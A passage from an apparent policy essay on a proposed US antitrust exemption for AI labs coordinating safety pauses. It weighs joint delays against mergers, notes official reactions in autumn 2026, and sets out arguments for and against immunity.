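| Delaying new models for six months | Yes, after notice, if safety is the real purpose |
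| Training a model to defend power grids against AI attacks | Possibly |
| Training a model that each lab will sell | No |
| Merging | No |

The model for power grids is the hardest case. Labs could say that it protected critical infrastructure from hostile AI, which is one of the listed risks. But their researchers would learn how competitors train large models, and they can't unlearn it. If one lab's next commercial model used a method from the project, a plaintiff could argue that the controls had failed, and the labs would have to prove otherwise. They might be safer with an agreement under section 708, although the procedure is slower.

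Labs that planned to sell the joint model might describe the venture as a limit on training, since they would do one large training run instead of three. A judge could accept that their promise not to do the other two runs was exempt and still apply section 1 of the Sherman Act to their joint work.

The rules on delays also leave a gap unrelated to mergers. They cover limits on the development "of artificial intelligence" but do not specify that the AI must be the companies' own. So several labs and a cloud company could agree to refuse computing power to a start-up whose safety practices they considered reckless. That would normally be a boycott, but the ban on boycotts does not apply to this part of the exemption. The companies would still have to prove that safety was their only real purpose, and a judge would have good reason to doubt it. Congress could close the gap by limiting the protection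 to each company's own models.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Google, several AI safety groups and conservative think tanks supported the bills in July. Gail Slater, the former head of the Antitrust Division, called the exemption well crafted. At the time, the sponsors were mostly promoting the exemption as a defence against Chinese espionage.

The argument changed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for a joint slowdown with the government's help. Anthropic had already said, in an essay on self-improving AI quoted by Lawfare, that it expected to slow or pause its work if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner".

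The labs' existing cooperation is much more limited. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation, but only of models they had already released, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre.

Officials and politicians reacted to the idea of an exemption with suspicion:

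- On 15 September two Republican senators rejected it, according to Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, a blog post whose headline includes the words "Are you freaking nuts".
- That month the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned whether companies were sincere when they asked for regulation and for exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports.
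- In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Between these statements, on 29 September, the White House reached an accord with the AI industry, Nextgov reported. The accord could not give the labs immunity, because under *Socony-Vacuum* immunity requires authority from Congress. The "moat-digging" remark a few weeks later suggests that the administration had not agreed to support a broad exemption.

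The administration wants labs to cooperate against foreign copying, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. Its disagreement with the labs is therefore mainly about cooperation to slow AI development, which S. 5105 would also protect.

### The case for immunity

The fullest defence of the bill is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), by members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. The general argument for immunity has three steps:

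1. Competition pushes labs to release models before they have made them safe.
2. Fear of antitrust lawsuits keeps the labs from solving this problem together.
3. Only an exemption would remove that fear.

A lab that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that does not. An executive order asks labs to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Suppose two labs would both prefer to allow 90 days. If only one does, its competitor gets a 60-day head start, but if they agree on 90 days, neither gets a head start.

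The evidence for this pressure comes largely from people inside the industry, and some recent events are evidence against it. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Neither company needed an agreement with a rival to do this. Business customers also have reasons to pay for safe models. These examples weaken the claim that competition always prevents caution, but they do not show how long a lab would hold back a model while a competitor was selling something similar.

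**Fear of lawsuits.** Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. He said America's lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. A March article in Lawfare argues that companies may avoid cooperating because they think enforcers might object, even if the cooperation is legal.

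Companies that want immunity have a motive to exaggerate this fear, and rivals may keep secrets for commercial reasons but cite legal advice. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. ICLE explains that better evidence is hard to find because most of the harm consists of projects that companies never started. The September lawsuit does show that subscribers will sue over little more than public statements.

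**The need for an exemption.** Just Security presumes that current law already permits some sharing of information about AI risks. A statutory exemption for that sharing would mainly provide certainty, as the 2015 act did for cybersecurity.

A court might treat agreements to delay models as illegal per se, and even under the rule of reason, the 1978 *Professional Engineers* ruling would hinder a safety defence. The argument for an exemption is therefore much stronger for a joint pause than for exchanging warnings about hackers, even though the pause is what most alarms the bill's critics.

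A six-month pause by every American lab could also erase the entire lead Meserole described if Chinese labs kept advancing at their present rate. To reduce this risk, Just Security suggests that labs could instead keep training but agree to give new models only to trusted customers at first, which would make the models harder to copy. All the labs with comparable models would have to take part, because a foreign company needs access to only one of those models.

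### From cooperation to a merger

A supporter of a joint pause might argue that a merger would work better. Each lab in a pause has a reason to cheat and could keep training in secret. Merged labs would no longer be rivals with a reason to deceive each other, and nobody would have to check whether each was keeping its promise.

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the race. If those three kept working at full speed, the merged lab would face much the same pressure as before, though it might have more computing power. All five would have to merge to end the race within the United States. That would leave American customers with one domestic supplier of frontier models and would still not bind any lab in China.

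A pause is also easier to reverse than a merger. If the danger turned out to be smaller than the labs had feared, they could end the agreement and compete again, whereas a merged lab would be much harder to split.

Passing S. 5105 would weaken the case for a merger in another way, by adding a less restrictive alternative. If the labs could legally agree to test models for longer or release them later, they would struggle to explain why they needed common ownership. The merger's supporters would have to show either that the labs had tried such agreements and the agreements had failed, or that no outsider could detect cheating.

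### Objections

Many antitrust lawyers think existing law is good enough. Miller finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can already work together on safety in several ways, with different degrees of protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the antitrust agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple damages. The Act could help Deal B, as long as the labs limited their cooperation to research and production and did not use it to control each other's sales.

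Just Security replies that the act suits formal contracts rather than the quick, informal exchanges that security researchers need. A researcher who discovers a way to make several companies' models leak dangerous information cannot wait for lawyers to draft a joint venture agreement. Business review letters often take months too, though the Justice Department issued one quickly to medical distributors in 2020, which suggests that the delay depends partly on the department's priorities.

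Others would prefer the agencies to publish guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts consulted in November. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or promptly answer companies that asked for advice. One warned of a long history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued that technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. CEI, a free-market group, has asked the agencies for guidance on AI safety and security in particular.

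American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* notes that when the agencies began consulting on a replacement for their withdrawn guidelines on cooperation, they told companies to rely on the statutes and case law. The Mercatus Center wants the new guidance to favour AI joint ventures that are limited to research and development before a product goes on sale and do not needlessly restrict competition afterwards. A version of Deal B that ended before the labs sold anything would meet that description.

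The history of cybersecurity supports both sides. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a statute 20 months later. Guidance was useful, but it could not stop a customer or a state from suing, or make a coordinated delay legal. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that guidance balancing safety against competition might conflict with *Professional Engineers*.

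The charge that leading AI companies want an exemption to protect themselves from competition is harder to answer. Market leaders benefit from a pause because they can keep selling their current models while smaller rivals agree not to release better ones. They also save money on training, and they can define the risks in ways that count most heavily against open-weight models. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

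Supporters of S. 5105 reply that start-ups could use the exemption too, and that a company trying to protect its profits would fail to prove that safety was its only purpose. But that requirement works only if somebody sues, and the notices would be secret and the Justice Department might not want to challenge an agreement that the president favoured. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the labs to publish a summary of each delay and by setting an expiry date.

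Ferguson's doubt about companies that want both regulation and an exemption is less persuasive. A lab could reasonably want binding rules for everyone and, until Congress passes them, permission to agree on temporary ones. His suspicion would be more justified if the labs opposed a specific regulation while seeking the exemption. One of the Chamber's experts would have the government regulate frontier models before their release instead of granting an exemption. If a regulator ordered every lab to wait 90 days, the labs would not need an agreement among themselves to do so.

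An exemption could also concentrate power, and a merger would do so far more than a pause. With separate labs, several boards can refuse an unwise plan, and customers or officials who distrust one company can use another. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the department had contracts with three other developers. If all four had belonged to one national lab, its refusal could have left the military without a frontier model, or officials would have needed to pressure only one board to get their way.

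Supporters of a merger can answer that one lab would be easier to inspect than five, and that fewer labs would mean fewer places where a dangerous model could escape control. But a regulator with enough staff and the right to inspect every lab could provide much of the same oversight without a merger.
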